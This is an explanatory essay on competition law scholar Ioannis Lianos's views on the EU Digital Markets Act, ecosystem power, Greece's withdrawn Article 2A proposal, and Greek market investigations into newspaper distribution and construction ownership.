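# Ioannis Lianos on Ex Ante Digital Regulation and Antitrust Enforcement

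## The Digital Markets Act and the limits of antitrust

Ioannis Lianos is a professor of competition law at University College London, and much of his work concerns how the law should deal with the power of large digital firms. Governments have two main ways to do this. Antitrust enforcement, which Europeans usually call competition law, acts against a firm after it is proven to have broken a general rule that applies to every company. Ex ante regulation sets duties in advance for certain firms, which must meet them even if no one has shown harm in the particular case. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), in force since November 2022, is an ex ante law for a handful of very large platforms. Lianos thinks that antitrust alone misses much of what makes these platforms powerful, and that the new rules have to work alongside both antitrust and the platforms' own private rules.

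Lianos has also worked on the question in government. The European University Institute's profile, *Ioannis Lianos*, lists him as president of Greece's competition authority, the Hellenic Competition Commission, from August 2019 to January 2024, though the Competition Appeal Tribunal in London, where he has sat since January 2024, gives December 2023 as the end of that term. During those years he belonged to the Greek delegation that negotiated the DMA, and he chaired the commission that prepared the Greek competition reform of January 2022. According to ProMarket's *Ioannis Lianos* page, he also sat in 2023 and 2024 on the High Level Group, which advises the European Commission on the DMA. His part in negotiating the DMA is relevant when he praises it, though he does so less than one might expect. He holds two doctorates, one in competition law and economics and the other in sociology, according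 to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Ioannis Lianos*.

### One practice under two laws

A search engine that also runs a price-comparison service can put its own service at the top of the results. Competition lawyers call this self-preferencing, and the EU has dealt with it under both antitrust law and the Digital Markets Act.

The antitrust rule, Article 102 of the EU treaty, prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, which means strong market power in a defined market. The article has no specific rules on search engines or rankings, so the Commission has to define the market, show that the firm dominates it and that its conduct was an abuse, and then hear any justification. Podszun (2023), in *From Competition Law to Platform Regulation*, follows these steps through the Google Shopping case. The Commission began investigating in 2010, after complaints from rivals. In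 June 2017 it found that Google had used its strength in general search to win a strong position in price comparison, by favouring Google Shopping in the results while rivals such as Idealo appeared far down the page. It fined Google €2.42 billion. The General Court sided with the Commission in November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal in September 2024.

The case was also legally difficult, according to Podszun, because the conduct fitted none of the established types of abuse. The Commission could treat it as an existing type or create a new one, and either approach might fail in court. The General Court eventually supplied the missing theory of abuse itself. Critics of the remedy thought that it changed very little, or even left Google better off. The case was unusually long, however. Akman (2022), in *Regulating Competition in Digital Platform Markets*, points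 to its several rounds of settlement talks and cites a study that found abuse cases take an average of five years from first step to decision. That is still a long time in a market with network effects, where each new user makes the leading service more attractive to the next one.

Under the DMA, the Commission first designates certain companies as gatekeepers. A gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU market, holds an entrenched position, and runs a "core platform service" through which many businesses reach their customers. The law lists these services, which include search engines, app stores, operating systems and social networks. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it has either €7.5 billion of annual turnover in Europe or a market value of €75 billion, and also has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users. It named the first six gatekeepers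 in September 2023.

A gatekeeper must then meet every obligation in the law that applies to its service. Article 6(5) forbids it to treat its own products "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar products from others. The Commission need not define a market or show that any rival lost traffic, and the gatekeeper cannot defend the practice as efficient. The gatekeeper must also show that it complies. If the Commission finds non-compliance three times within eight years, it can impose structural measures, up to a break-up.

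Podszun warns against making too much of the labels "before" and "after". Article 102 also binds firms from the outset, and the Commission checks DMA compliance after the fact. The more reliable contrast is between a broad standard, whose meaning emerges case by case, and a specific rule that a firm can read in advance. Germany has tried an approach in between. Its authority designates firms much as the Commission does, but those firms may still defend their conduct on efficiency grounds.

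### What a market definition leaves out

Better procedure might fix delay and vagueness, but Lianos's deeper complaint is that antitrust enforcers look for power in the wrong place.

Lianos would look to the ecosystem. *Towards a Legal Theory of Digital Ecosystems*, by Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt, with Lianos as principal drafter, defines an ecosystem as a community of independent actors whose contributions complement each other in a special way, fit together as modules, and need common rules to produce their full joint value. In the paper's example, Google's Play Store, thousands of developers design and update their own apps, so the ecosystem is not a single firm, but they all work within Google's rules. The firm that sets such rules and decides who may take part is called the orchestrator, and the independent suppliers are called complementors.

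"In a special way" carries much of the definition. Plenty of products go together without forming an ecosystem, as a kettle goes with electricity from any supplier. The complementarity has to be specific to these products, and it must take one of two forms. It may be unique, as when an app cannot run at all without an operating system. Or it may be supermodular, which means that doing more of one thing raises the return on doing more of the other. Write V(a, p) for the value of a system with a apps and p phones, and let a′ and p′ be larger numbers of each. Then

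V(a′, p′) − V(a, p) > [V(a′, p) − V(a, p)] + [V(a, p′) − V(a, p)].

If extra apps alone would add 2 units of value and extra phones alone would add 3, adding both adds more than 5. This surplus belongs to no single participant, and in most digital ecosystems the orchestrator decides how to share it.

Antitrust defines a market by grouping products that customers would treat as substitutes. An ecosystem consists largely of complements, so this method splits it into separate markets. Lianos and colleagues argue that if an authority studies each side of a platform separately, it misses the feedback between them, in which more buyers attract more sellers, who attract more buyers. If it studies the sides together, it still asks whether the firm dominates one market and overlooks who depends on whom. An orchestrator that controls one bottleneck can extend its influence into neighbouring markets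 where it has many competitors. It can also hold great power over its own complementors without dominating any market, which they call a "black spot" of traditional law. A 2021 Greek proposal, known as Article 2A, was an earlier attempt to address this gap.

*Ecosystems and competition law in theory and practice*, an earlier paper by Lianos and the strategy scholar Michael Jacobides, treats competition as taking place in the ecosystem instead of the product market. A 2021 report by the Hellenic Competition Commission, published while Lianos was its president, included a section on how current competition law "cannot handle the complex economics of ecosystems". Lianos goes further in *Ecosystem Competition* (2026), his own slides for a talk in Washington, and calls market definition "not necessary" where the inquiry is about power or anticompetitive effects.

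"Cannot handle" now looks a little strong, and the evidence against it comes largely from Lianos's own work. He and his colleagues describe several European judgments that move toward their view. In Google Android (2022), the General Court accepted that an ecosystem's connected markets may need to be examined at several levels. In Android Auto (2025), the Court of Justice made it easier to demand interoperability, the ability of different firms' systems to work together, from a dominant platform whose infrastructure was designed to be open to others. A firm seeking access to such a platform no longer has to show that it could not do business without it. The Commission's 2024 notice on market definition also has a section on ecosystems, but Lianos and his colleagues find it too narrow because it mostly treats an ecosystem as one main product with add-ons, like a printer and its cartridges.

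### Seven kinds of power, four without a measure

If market power is too narrow a concept, something has to replace it. *A Coat of Many Colours* (Lianos and Carballa-Smichowski, 2022) aims to provide new concepts of economic power and ways to measure them. The following summarizes the paper's classification, which Lianos reproduced in his Washington slides.

| Kind of power | Where it comes from | Metric or model? |
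|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The other party has no reasonable alternative in a negotiation | No |
| Process-based | A credible threat to reduce another party's gains | Yes |
| Standard market power | A market structure that lets a firm move prices or quantities | Yes |
| Bottleneck | Control of something others need, or of users who cannot easily leave | Yes |
| Social exchange | One partner in creating value depends more on the other | No |
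| Panopticon | A position from which a firm can collect valuable information | No |
| Architectural | The ability to shape how an industry fits together | No |

An app store has bottleneck power when it is the only practical way onto a phone, because a developer who loses access to the store also loses the customers. A marketplace operator has panopticon power, named after the prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. The operator sees what each seller sells and at what price, and can use that knowledge when it sets fees or launches a rival product. Google Android is again an example of architectural power. Google's "anti-fragmentation" obligations kept phone makers from selling devices with incompatible versions of Android. Terms like these help determine which kinds of phone and which rival operating systems can exist.

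Of the seven types of power, only standard market power operates purely between competitors at the same level. The others can operate along a chain of suppliers and customers, which antitrust authorities have examined less often. The table lists no metric for four of the seven, including panopticon and architectural power, the two most distinctive of digital ecosystems. This is a problem for an authority that wants to bring an abuse case based on either, since it would have to prove in court a type of power that has no agreed measure.

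A list of fixed duties avoids the difficulty. The DMA uses user numbers and turnover to measure size, and requires gatekeepers to share certain data with the businesses that use them. This reduces an informational advantage without officials having to quantify it. However, the DMA does not cover smaller orchestrators, even if their complementors depend on them completely.

### Against "natural order", and against power alone

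Lianos and colleagues sort existing views on who should write an ecosystem's rules into two "rhetorics", by which they mean underlying narratives more than schools of thought with members.

Those who use the "natural order" rhetoric take the orchestrator's private rules as given and want the state to hold back. Their position draws partly on transaction cost economics, according to which courts leave disputes inside a firm alone because the parties know the facts better than a judge could and because appeals to a court would undermine the firm's hierarchy. Applied to an ecosystem, this reasoning makes a restriction on a developer look like ordinary management. The position also draws on work by David Teece and others on "dynamic capabilities", a firm's ability to recombine its resources as conditions change. Gregory Sidak and Teece want authorities to give market share less weight, since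 a new innovator may soon unseat today's leader. Some economists in this tradition accept higher mark-ups in exchange for faster productivity growth. This is a serious argument because, if they are right, regulation that reduces an orchestrator's profits may harm consumers more by slowing innovation than it helps them by lowering prices.

Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt answer that the orchestrator often competes with the firms it regulates. It can keep complementors from building their own capabilities, which also harms innovation. They add that it resembles a government without a separation of powers, and they cite research by Annabelle Gawer and Martín Harracá in which platforms enforced their rules selectively against misbehaving complementors. The strength of this reply depends on where the next important innovation is likely to come from. They believe that much important innovation comes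 from decentralised and even non-profit settings, but their only example is OpenAI's origin as a non-profit.

In the "power" rhetoric, an orchestrator structures its ecosystem for its own benefit. It may prefer tight central control even if this lowers the total value, provided that its own share rises. For example, it does better with 40 out of 80 than with 30 out of 100. The three are much closer to this view, but they still call it reductionist. Without common rules, participants fail to coordinate and don't create the joint value. Somebody has to set technical standards and decide who may join, and a law that treated all such decisions as mere domination would block useful ones.

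They propose a mixture in which public law would impose duties such as non-discrimination or limits on abusive termination, the orchestrator would still write much of the detail, and complementors and users would have a formal say in it. The right mixture would vary by problem and country, and would be chosen after comparing the available institutions. This fits an earlier position. *Rethinking Competition*, an April 2021 article that ProMarket lists under Lianos's name and that Evolution Ltd's *Rethinking Competition* (2021) reposted, describes recent regulatory efforts as "a complement rather than a substitute" for the traditional tools.

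### What the DMA gets right, and what it lacks

Lianos and colleagues class the DMA as a strong form of public governance, close to modern utility regulation, although it leaves prices and market entry alone. They endorse its premise that private rules alone will not keep markets open and fair, and its aim of promoting competition inside ecosystems as well as between them. They also approve of how little discretion it leaves. A gatekeeper may depart from some duties to protect security, privacy or the integrity of its service, which all have a public side, but not for commercial convenience. They also point to the Commission's power to investigate whether the lists of services and practices need additions, through which new AI services might be covered. Their praise is for the DMA's design, and they offer no figures on what it has changed in any market.

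Some of the gaps they find concern the DMA's scope. The DMA protects fairness and contestability (the chance for newcomers to challenge an incumbent), but ecosystems can also harm democratic debate and fundamental rights. The EU deals with some of those harms in the Digital Services Act, and with data held by firms below gatekeeper size in the Data Act. A writer in Network Law Review makes the more basic criticism that viewing platforms as one more sales channel is "reductive" because it leaves out how the participants produce value.

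Another difficulty is how well the DMA fits different ecosystems. Lianos and his co-authors compare it with the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024, under which the regulator designates firms on qualitative criteria and writes a code of conduct for each. A firm may defend conduct that breaches its code if the benefits to users outweigh the harm to competition, so long as effective competition survives. They say the UK approach leaves more room to consider the particular features of each ecosystem.

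Gatekeepers may also comply only on paper. Organisations under outside pressure sometimes adopt the structures outsiders want to see but carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. Greenwashing is a familiar example. A law that requires gatekeepers to demonstrate their own compliance seems especially open to this. As a remedy, the three suggest continuous monitoring, with regular dialogue between regulators and the people affected, and room to adjust the rules as both sides learn.

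### Akman's objection

The hardest criticism of the DMA's fixed duties concerns the feature that is supposed to make them fast. Pınar Akman, a law professor at Leeds, examined the draft of 2020 and 2021. She criticizes the duties Europe chose and leaves aside whether it should have ex ante rules at all. She has disclosed that Google commissioned an earlier article of hers on its search case, and that she has no current ties to technology companies.

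Akman argues that many of the duties in the draft Act are outcomes of antitrust cases rewritten as general rules, which does not make the facts any simpler. To apply the ban on self-preferencing, someone still has to decide which outside services are "similar" to Google's and what a non-discriminatory ranking would have looked like. In its own impact assessment, the Commission had rejected broad bans, such as one on self-preferencing in general, that "would require an in-depth competition like analysis", and Akman cannot see how the ban in the draft differed. Prohibitions are also harder to police than instructions, because the regulator must find out whether the firm did something forbidden. Seven of the eighteen duties she counted were prohibitions. She fears that the Commission will end up running investigations much like its antitrust investigations.

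She also argues that the law, which has no efficiency defence, bans some conduct even when it helps users. She would cut the list of obligations rather than add such a defence, which would slow everything down. The list would keep only duties that a gatekeeper can carry out alone and without judgement, such as letting people uninstall pre-installed apps or take their data elsewhere, and bans on conduct with no benefits worth keeping. The adopted Article 6(5) does not meet that test because it still requires "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory" conditions for ranking.

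Lianos and his co-authors do not discuss Akman's article, but their work partly answers it. Akman values case-by-case analysis because it is more accurate. If Lianos and his co-authors are right about ecosystems, much of that accuracy concerns effects within a defined market, and an authority could assess those effects perfectly while missing a complementor's dependence on the orchestrator. This is a good reason to doubt that antitrust alone would do better, but it does not make a word like "fair" easier to apply.

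Lianos and his co-authors are closer to her view of lost benefits than their support for strong regulation suggests, since they too insist that private rules create value. Google made such a claim in Google Android, where it defended its anti-fragmentation terms as protection for the Android ecosystem. The General Court rejected this defence on the evidence, partly because Android had grown so fast from the early 2010s that a continuing threat to its survival was implausible. The DMA does without this kind of proceeding. The British exemption would let a regulator hear such arguments within an ex ante regime, but it would also bring back some of the delay that the DMA's drafters wanted to eliminate. Lianos and his co-authors do not say how much of that delay they would accept.

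## The Greek proposal on abuse of power in ecosystems

Lianos had a chance to put his view of ecosystem power into Greek law. In early 2020, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2021*, Greece set up a committee to revise its Competition Act, partly to implement an EU directive that strengthens national competition authorities. Lianos chaired the committee while he led the Hellenic Competition Commission, which would enforce the revised Act. The committee's draft included a new Article 2A, which never reached Parliament. It would have prohibited firms from abusing their power in an ecosystem of "structural importance for competition", even if they dominated no market.

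### How the clause appeared and disappeared

According to Business Daily's *The crucial battle over supervision of ecosystems*, Lianos said on Twitter that the clause had been in the draft since August 2020. That was four months before the European Commission proposed the DMA, although the Commission had been consulting on ex ante rules for platforms since June. Article 2A therefore probably began as an attempt to fix competition law and came to complement the DMA later.

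The proposal's wording changed over time. *Competition Enforcement and Regulatory Alternatives*, the Hellenic Competition Commission's May 2021 note to the OECD, described a ban on abuse of a "central position" in ecosystems of "paramount importance". The note cites a paper by Jacobides and Lianos, who examine the Greek proposal at length and draw on their involvement in the regulatory process. Lianos is connected to the paper, the note and the draft, so their agreement is not independent support for the clause.

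On 6 August 2021 the government published the draft, which now included the phrase "structural importance", for a two-week consultation. DLA Piper's *Special competition rules on digital ecosystems* (2021) analysed the text a month later. It mostly agrees with the summary in Lianos's 2026 Washington slides, but differs on some points that could have decided cases.

The Greek Ministry of Development and Investments' bill, *Εκσυγχρονισμός του δικαίου ανταγωνισμού για την ψηφιακή εποχή* ("Modernisation of competition law for the digital age"), kept its digital title when it went to Parliament but did not include Article 2A. It added an Article 1A, which forbids a firm to invite another to join a cartel and restricts some price disclosures. Parliament passed the bill as Law 4886/2022 in January 2022. The Hellenic Competition Commission has since consulted on guidelines for Article 1A.

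### The legal test

An authority using Article 2A would first have had to identify an ecosystem. According to DLA Piper, this could be a network of firms that carry out largely interdependent activities for the same group of users, or a platform that connects such firms. The platform could be an intermediary, such as an online marketplace, or infrastructure on which others develop and supply interdependent products, such as a mobile operating system.

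In Lianos's slides, the platform serves the "same/different" user groups, while DLA Piper mentions only the same group. If a cloud provider hosted one firm that sells software to hospitals and another that sells games to teenagers, it might fall outside the clause on DLA Piper's reading, because its customers do not target the same users. Lianos also lists features that DLA Piper leaves out, such as feedback loops between groups of users, sunk costs that lock complementors in, and a whole worth more than its parts. These would bring the legal definition close to the academic one, which requires a special complementarity between the products. Without them, the clause could have covered almost any intermediary with business customers.

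The ecosystem then had to be important enough, which for Lianos means that staying out of it substantially affects other firms' business. According to DLA Piper, the authority would have weighed the ecosystem's economic strength, market share or income against one or more sectors of the Greek economy. It would also have considered the ecosystem's access to competitively sensitive data and to businesses that rely on it to reach customers, and how far outsiders needed it to buy or sell in Greece. The comparison with a Greek sector is the main difference from the DMA, whose thresholds measure size across Europe, because a platform that is small by European standards could still be very important to Greek hotels or farmers.

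The authority also had to consider the ecosystem's business model as a whole and any well-supported justification the parties offered for their practices. DLA Piper lists these among the factors for structural importance, which is an odd place for them. In an ordinary abuse case, a firm justifies its conduct after the authority has made a case against it. Under Article 2A, a good justification might have helped show that the ecosystem was not structurally important, which is a different question from whether a practice was harmful.

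The clause did not cover ecosystems with enough rivals, but Lianos and DLA Piper describe this exception differently. Lianos describes a presumption of importance that falls away if at least four independent and viable alternatives exist. DLA Piper describes a cut-off, under which an ecosystem is not structurally important once users have four such alternatives. The firm would presumably have had to prove that the alternatives existed under Lianos's version, but the burden of proof is less clear under DLA Piper's. DLA Piper accepts that a number gives firms some certainty, but says four may look arbitrary and that the government did not explain it in its impact assessment.

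Counting alternatives also raises a problem for Lianos's wider argument. The authority would have to decide which services users would accept instead, and for which users, which is much the same task as defining a market. The draft he helped write would therefore have required a good deal of market definition, despite his doubts about it.

For the position of power itself, Lianos gives four indicators:

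- control of necessary resources and infrastructure;
- the capacity to set rules for how the ecosystem operates and who has access;
- increased bargaining power over users;
- users who depend on the ecosystem and have no alternative.

DLA Piper does not list these indicators. The closest outside check is *Ecosystems in Competition Law* (2025) by Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, which summarises the criteria that Jacobides and Lianos use for a "central position". The first three match, but Yoo's fourth is control over services that third parties find essential. Neither Lianos's slides nor Yoo's summary explains how many indicators are enough, or what happens when they conflict. An orchestrator sets the rules of its ecosystem almost by definition, so rule-setting alone gives an authority little information.

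Finally, the authority had to prove an abuse. In a note to the OECD, the Hellenic Competition Commission said it would have to explain the nature of the "ecosystem failure", show that a firm had abused its central position, and identify the practices at fault. This is a much heavier burden than the European Commission carries under the DMA, and it is the least developed part of the proposal. The note does not define an ecosystem failure, and DLA Piper's commentary, which goes through the threshold factor by factor, gives no examples of abuse. Courts have had decades to develop the categories of abuse under Article 102, and Google Shopping still did not fit them neatly, so the first defendant under Article 2A would have had ample room to dispute whether its conduct was an abuse.

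### Between antitrust and the DMA

The authority presented the clause to the OECD as a complement to the DMA. The EU would deal with the largest platforms, and the Greek authority would act after the fact against problems in other ecosystems. The clause was meant for firms that many businesses depend on but are neither dominant in a market nor gatekeepers. DLA Piper thought its scope was wide enough to cover such firms. EU law allows such a clause because member states may apply stricter competition rules than Article 102 to the conduct of a single firm.

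Germany had already gone further toward ex ante regulation. Section 19a of its competition act, in force since January 2021, lets the authority prohibit practices from a statutory list once it has designated a firm as having "paramount significance for competition across markets". The Greek draft had no such list, so the Greek authority would have had to build each case from the facts.

This made Article 2A slower but more adaptable. It could have dealt with a harmful practice that no legislator had foreseen, and the authority could have weighed efficiencies, which the DMA largely excludes. The clause would have addressed conduct that antitrust overlooks but done little to speed up enforcement, so a small business that depended on a platform would still have had to wait for an investigation and probably for appeals.

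### Booking platforms and Greek tourism

Lianos's own example came from tourism, which Business Daily puts at about 25% of Greek GDP. Airbnb, Booking.com and Expedia influence a significant part of the country's hotel and short-term rental business. The argument at the time was that they could do so without dominating any particular market or meeting the gatekeeper criteria. They can also affect how revenue is split between the platform and the hotel or landlord.

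The authority never had a chance to apply the test to these companies, but we can see roughly how it would have gone. A booking site easily fits DLA Piper's description of a platform, since it is an intermediary between travellers and hotels that all want the same travellers. It fits the academic definition less well, because two hotels in Corfu are mostly substitutes, and a room does not need Booking.com the way an app needs an operating system. The complementarity is between hotels and travellers, the two sides of the site.

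Structural importance would have been the strongest part of the case. The authority could have compared the bookings made through a site with the income of Greek hotels, and asked how many hotels would lose a large share of their foreign guests if they left the site. A site that brought a typical island hotel 40% of its guests (an invented figure) would matter a great deal to that hotel, even if the site had strong competitors across Europe.

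The four alternatives would have caused more trouble. The example names only three companies, and many of the other familiar brands are not independent of them. Booking's parent company owns Agoda, and Expedia's owns Hotels.com and Vrbo. Airbnb may be a good alternative for someone with a flat to let but a poor one for a hotel with 300 rooms. The result also depends on whose alternatives count. A traveller can compare five sites in ten minutes, but a hotel may need to be on all five if each brings guests who do not look at the others. The site might therefore escape the clause if judged from the traveller's side, even though hotels could find the site hard to avoid.

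To show a position of power, the authority could have pointed to the site's control over ranking, commissions and the terms on which hotels may join. It would then have had to identify a specific abuse, such as pushing a hotel down the search results whenever the hotel offered a cheaper room on its own website. The authority would have had to explain why this harmed the ecosystem, perhaps because it kept hotels from competing on price outside the site, and then answer the likely defence that hotels would otherwise use the site as a free advertisement.

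The example is now somewhat weaker. In May 2024 the European Commission designated Booking as a gatekeeper for Booking.com, after the company reported that it met the DMA's thresholds. Since November 2024 Booking has had to follow the DMA's obligations, which include a ban on preventing businesses from offering better prices elsewhere. Hotels therefore no longer need a Greek authority to prove an ecosystem failure in order to challenge that practice.

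Lianos was right that Booking's power over hotels deserved attention, but the EU supplied the missing rule for Booking about two and a half years after the Greek bill passed without Article 2A. The EU designated Booking because of its size in Europe, regardless of how much Greek hotels depended on it. The designation did not cover Airbnb or Expedia. A clause like Article 2A would still have been useful for them and for smaller platforms that matter to only one country, but those are less striking examples than the one Lianos chose.

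### Support and criticism

Business Daily reports that SETE, the Greek Tourism Confederation, was among the groups supporting the clause, because abusive practices by platforms could hurt hotels and landlords. Hotels also have an interest in lower commissions, whether or not a platform has abused its power. Sources at the competition authority said that the clause would protect consumers and innovation, and that Germany and Austria had already passed similar provisions.

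The support from consumer groups is weaker evidence of support for the ecosystem clause than it first appears. In December 2021 BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and two Greek associations, EKPIZO and KEPKA, urged the development minister to send the bill to Parliament. In their letter, *Greek draft law "Modernization of Competition Law for the Digital Age"* (2021), they complained that a few firms dominate digital markets, but did not mention the clause. They said much more about telecoms, noting that mobile services in Greece cost more than twice the EU average across the offers studied, and wanted the competition authority to have full powers in that sector.

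The most common legal objection was a lack of certainty. DLA Piper thought that the open-ended factors gave the authority useful flexibility but made it harder for firms to know where they stood. It also questioned how effective the rules would be in a market as small as Greece's, especially once the DMA was in force. A company could have faced EU obligations and a separate Greek abuse case over related conduct. Lianos replied that the clause would fill gaps left by the DMA, which is a good answer for platforms below the DMA's thresholds but a weak one for gatekeepers.

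Yoo's criticism is more fundamental. He doubts that the ecosystem concept adds anything to existing law on bundles, aftermarkets (such as printer cartridges) and vertical integration. He also objects to criteria based on a firm's importance, because a firm can become important by making a better product. Penalising such a firm lowers the expected reward for innovation, which reduces innovation. Samsung and Huawei both struggled to replace Android with their own systems, which he takes as a sign that Android's position may reflect real technical achievement.

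Yoo's objection goes too far if applied to Article 2A. Importance was only the threshold, as dominance is under Article 102, and the authority still had to prove an abuse. Yoo is writing about the criteria in Jacobides and Lianos, and does not mention this requirement. But his worry still applies if the law leaves "abuse" vague, because a successful firm then cannot easily tell which of its decisions might later count as abuse, and may avoid some that would have helped its users.

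Yoo also argues that businesses that resent their dependence on a platform are natural backers for a new rival, and that they have less reason to back one if regulators guarantee them good terms on the existing platform. This applies rather well to the hotels. He accepts that such regulation may be sensible where no rival could realistically enter. The four-alternatives rule partly limits regulation to those cases by exempting crowded fields, but a field with three platforms may still have room for a fourth.

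### Who stopped it

In his slides, Lianos blames the withdrawal on "opposition from telecom oligopoly and business interests". He was close to the events, but he was also the clause's main advocate. Business Daily's sources suggested that the development ministry had deleted the clause, but the newspaper does not name the opponents or give the ministry's reasons. The bill does not explain the omission either. Ministers may have preferred to wait for the DMA, which was close to adoption, but that is a guess.

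The Greek competition authority applies competition law in every sector except telecoms and post, where a separate regulator, EETT, does so. Some Greek publications had presented Article 2A as an intrusion on EETT's territory. Lianos replied that the clause had "nothing to do" with other authorities' responsibilities, and that the August 2021 text included it while leaving EETT's role intact. But BEUC said in its letter, which links to the consultation text, that the bill would let the competition authority intervene in telecoms where needed. They could both be right if the draft kept EETT's powers and also gave the competition authority some powers over telecoms.

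Telecoms companies may also have had a reason to dislike the clause itself. Greece had three mobile network operators. If an authority had treated one of them as the orchestrator of an ecosystem that included its phones, television and payment services, the company would have struggled to point to four independent alternatives. This makes Lianos's account plausible, but it does not show that the operators' objections changed the ministry's position.

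Lianos also said there had been "extensive discussion with market participants", some of whom clearly favoured the clause. Sources at his authority told Business Daily they regretted the lack of a thorough public debate. The formal consultation had lasted two weeks in August, when much of Greece is on holiday.

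## Market investigations and the design of regulators

Article 2A never reached a vote, but the Greek authority already had another way to act where no firm had broken the law. Article 11 of the Greek Competition Act lets it open a market investigation, which can end in binding measures for a whole sector. Under Lianos, the authority opened two, into newspaper distribution and construction. Neither market is digital, but the cases show how he used a power that lies between antitrust and ex ante regulation.

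### How Article 11 works

The Hellenic Competition Commission's *Απόφαση αριθ. 768/2022* (2022) ("Decision 768/2022"), its final decision on newspapers, sets out the full procedure. The authority's full board opens an investigation on its own initiative or at a minister's request. Within 90 days it must publish its reasons for thinking the sector lacks effective competition, and anyone may comment for at least 30 days. If it still sees a problem, it announces specific measures and consults again for at least 30 days.

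Before imposing measures, the authority must find that the sector lacks effective competition and that the ordinary rules on agreements, abuse of dominance and mergers are not enough to create it. The measures must be strictly necessary, suitable and proportionate. A firm that ignores them risks a fine of between €15,000 and 10% of its turnover. Anyone with a legal interest can ask the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, to annul the decision. Within two years the authority must review the measures and decide whether to relax, tighten or keep them.

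The Hellenic Competition Commission under Lianos interpreted the word "create" in Article 11 broadly. In October 2021, it argued that ordinary enforcement corrects the effects of a particular practice, whereas Article 11 calls for "prophylactic" measures that shape firms' incentives over time. Lianos had written about such remedies in a 2013 book chapter, which the Commission cites in its 2021 note to the OECD.

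A sector inquiry under Article 40 also starts from a suspicion that competition is not working, but it ends in a report. The authority can publish its findings and ask for comments, but it needs another power to change anything. In March 2020, the authority opened inquiries into e-commerce and financial technology. According to the Greek note in the OECD's *Market Studies and other Market Analysis Tools for Competition Authorities* (2025), the e-commerce inquiry identified a risk of self-preferencing by platforms. The inquiry also led to separate investigations in which the authority found illegal agreements between suppliers and sellers.

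Binding powers do not guarantee a better result. In 2007 the authority used Article 11's predecessor to require the fuel industry to report prices and disclose discounts. When it reviewed the industry again in 2008, the main problem, the system of compulsory oil stocks, remained. It issued further proposals in 2012 and has since opened a new fuel investigation under Article 11, with interim reports in 2024 and 2025. Many of the problems came from legislation, which the authority can only advise ministers to change.

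### One newspaper distributor

Greece had only one national press distribution agency, Argos, after the once larger Evropi left the market. Some publishers that depended on Argos also owned shares in it. The authority feared that Argos might favour these publishers by giving their rivals worse terms, a problem it called vertical common ownership.

To measure the incentive, the economist José Azar used an index called vGUPPI, which estimates how strongly a supplier is tempted to raise the costs of its owners' competitors. For a rival newspaper j, the version in the Hellenic Competition Commission's published decision amounts to

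vGUPPI(j) = Σ λ(i) × D(j,i) × m(i) × p(i) / c(j),

where the sum runs over each newspaper i whose publisher owns part of Argos. D is the share of j's readers who would switch to i if j were unavailable, m is i's profit margin, p is its price, and c is j's distribution cost per copy. The weight λ shows how much Argos cares about i's profit compared with its own.

In an invented example, a tenth of a newspaper's readers would switch to a shareholder's newspaper, which sells for €2 with a 50% margin. If the first newspaper pays €0.50 to distribute each copy and λ is 1, the index is 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 / 0.5, or 20%. Azar estimated λ at 0.43 for *Ta Nea* and *To Vima* and at 1.57 for *Parapolitika*. A λ above 1 means that Argos would give up more than a euro of its own profit to earn that newspaper one euro.

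Azar treated 10% as the threshold for concern. A critic, whose name the authority withheld, had capped λ at 1 and compared each shareholder's effect with the threshold separately. Azar replied that λ can exceed 1 and that the effects must be added because Argos has several publisher-owners. Azar is right on the economics, because a distributor that harms a rival benefits all of these owners.

The data were much weaker than the theory. They came from a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 267 read a newspaper and 101 would have bought another printed paper if theirs were unavailable. *Real News* was the paper of 13 readers (4.87%), so its estimated diversion of 7.7% represents one person. The index values in the table range from 0% to 48%, and only five of the ten newspapers exceed 10%, although Azar wrote that most of the values did.

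Azar expected the harm to appear more in the quality of journalism than in cover prices. Rival publishers were already short of money, and higher distribution costs would leave them less to spend on investigative reporting. This fitted the authority's view that it should interpret "effective competition" with press diversity in mind.

In December 2021 the case rapporteur, Maria Ioannidou, advised the board that it could not apply Article 11 at that time. The board, with Lianos presiding, went ahead in February 2022. It decided not to force publishers to sell their shares, and a majority chose a system for checking new shareholdings. A publisher with more than 10% of sales in its category must notify the authority if it acquires over 5% of Argos or the right to appoint a director. If an ombudsman then finds a vGUPPI above 10%, the publisher may keep the stake only if it stays out of Argos's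 decisions on commercial policy for press distribution and receives no confidential information about its competitors. The decision also bars managers of shareholder publishers from Argos's board.

Argos called the whole intervention unlawful and disproportionate. It argued that company law entitles shareholders to propose directors they trust, and that only Parliament could remove this right. It also pointed out that the authority and the auditors Baker Tilly had found its commercial policy fair. One board member, Ioannis Stefatos, doubted whether the information barriers suited this market. The decision also gives a practical reason for caution, since advertising spending on the printed press fell by more than 56% between 2014 and 2020 and publishers may be the only investors willing to keep the last distributor in business.

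This objection seems stronger to me than Argos's legal ones. A rule that makes ownership less attractive to publishers could leave the agency without capital, and then every newspaper would suffer. The board chose conditions over forced sales, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

### Two builders with a common shareholder

The construction case concerned horizontal common ownership, where one investor holds shares in competing firms. The Hellenic Competition Commission's *Publication of the Decision on the Regulatory Intervention in the Construction Sector* (2025) describes how an investment fund built up stakes in Greece's two largest construction groups. The decision's measures concern the groups Ellaktor and GEK Terna and the investor Reggeborgh. Merger control did not apply to the stakes because no single stake gave the fund control.

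If an investor owns 30% of one builder and 10% of another, it gains on one holding and loses on the other when the first builder wins a public contract by undercutting the second. The investor therefore has less reason to want aggressive bids, and it might also carry information between the two builders. The authority looked for such effects by estimating the effective number of firms in the industry and studying the offers in a set of large public tenders. Its interim report concluded that the common shareholding "may lead to" unilateral and coordinated effects, but did not conclude that the firms had colluded.

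The authority decided the case in January 2023, again by majority. If firms with a common shareholder together hold more than half of a relevant market, Ellaktor and GEK Terna must report any purchase of more than 5% of a competitor. They must also prevent sensitive information from passing between them through a common shareholder with more than 5% of each. As long as Reggeborgh controls Ellaktor and owns more than 1% of GEK Terna, its representatives must stay out of GEK Terna meetings that discuss confidential commercial policy.

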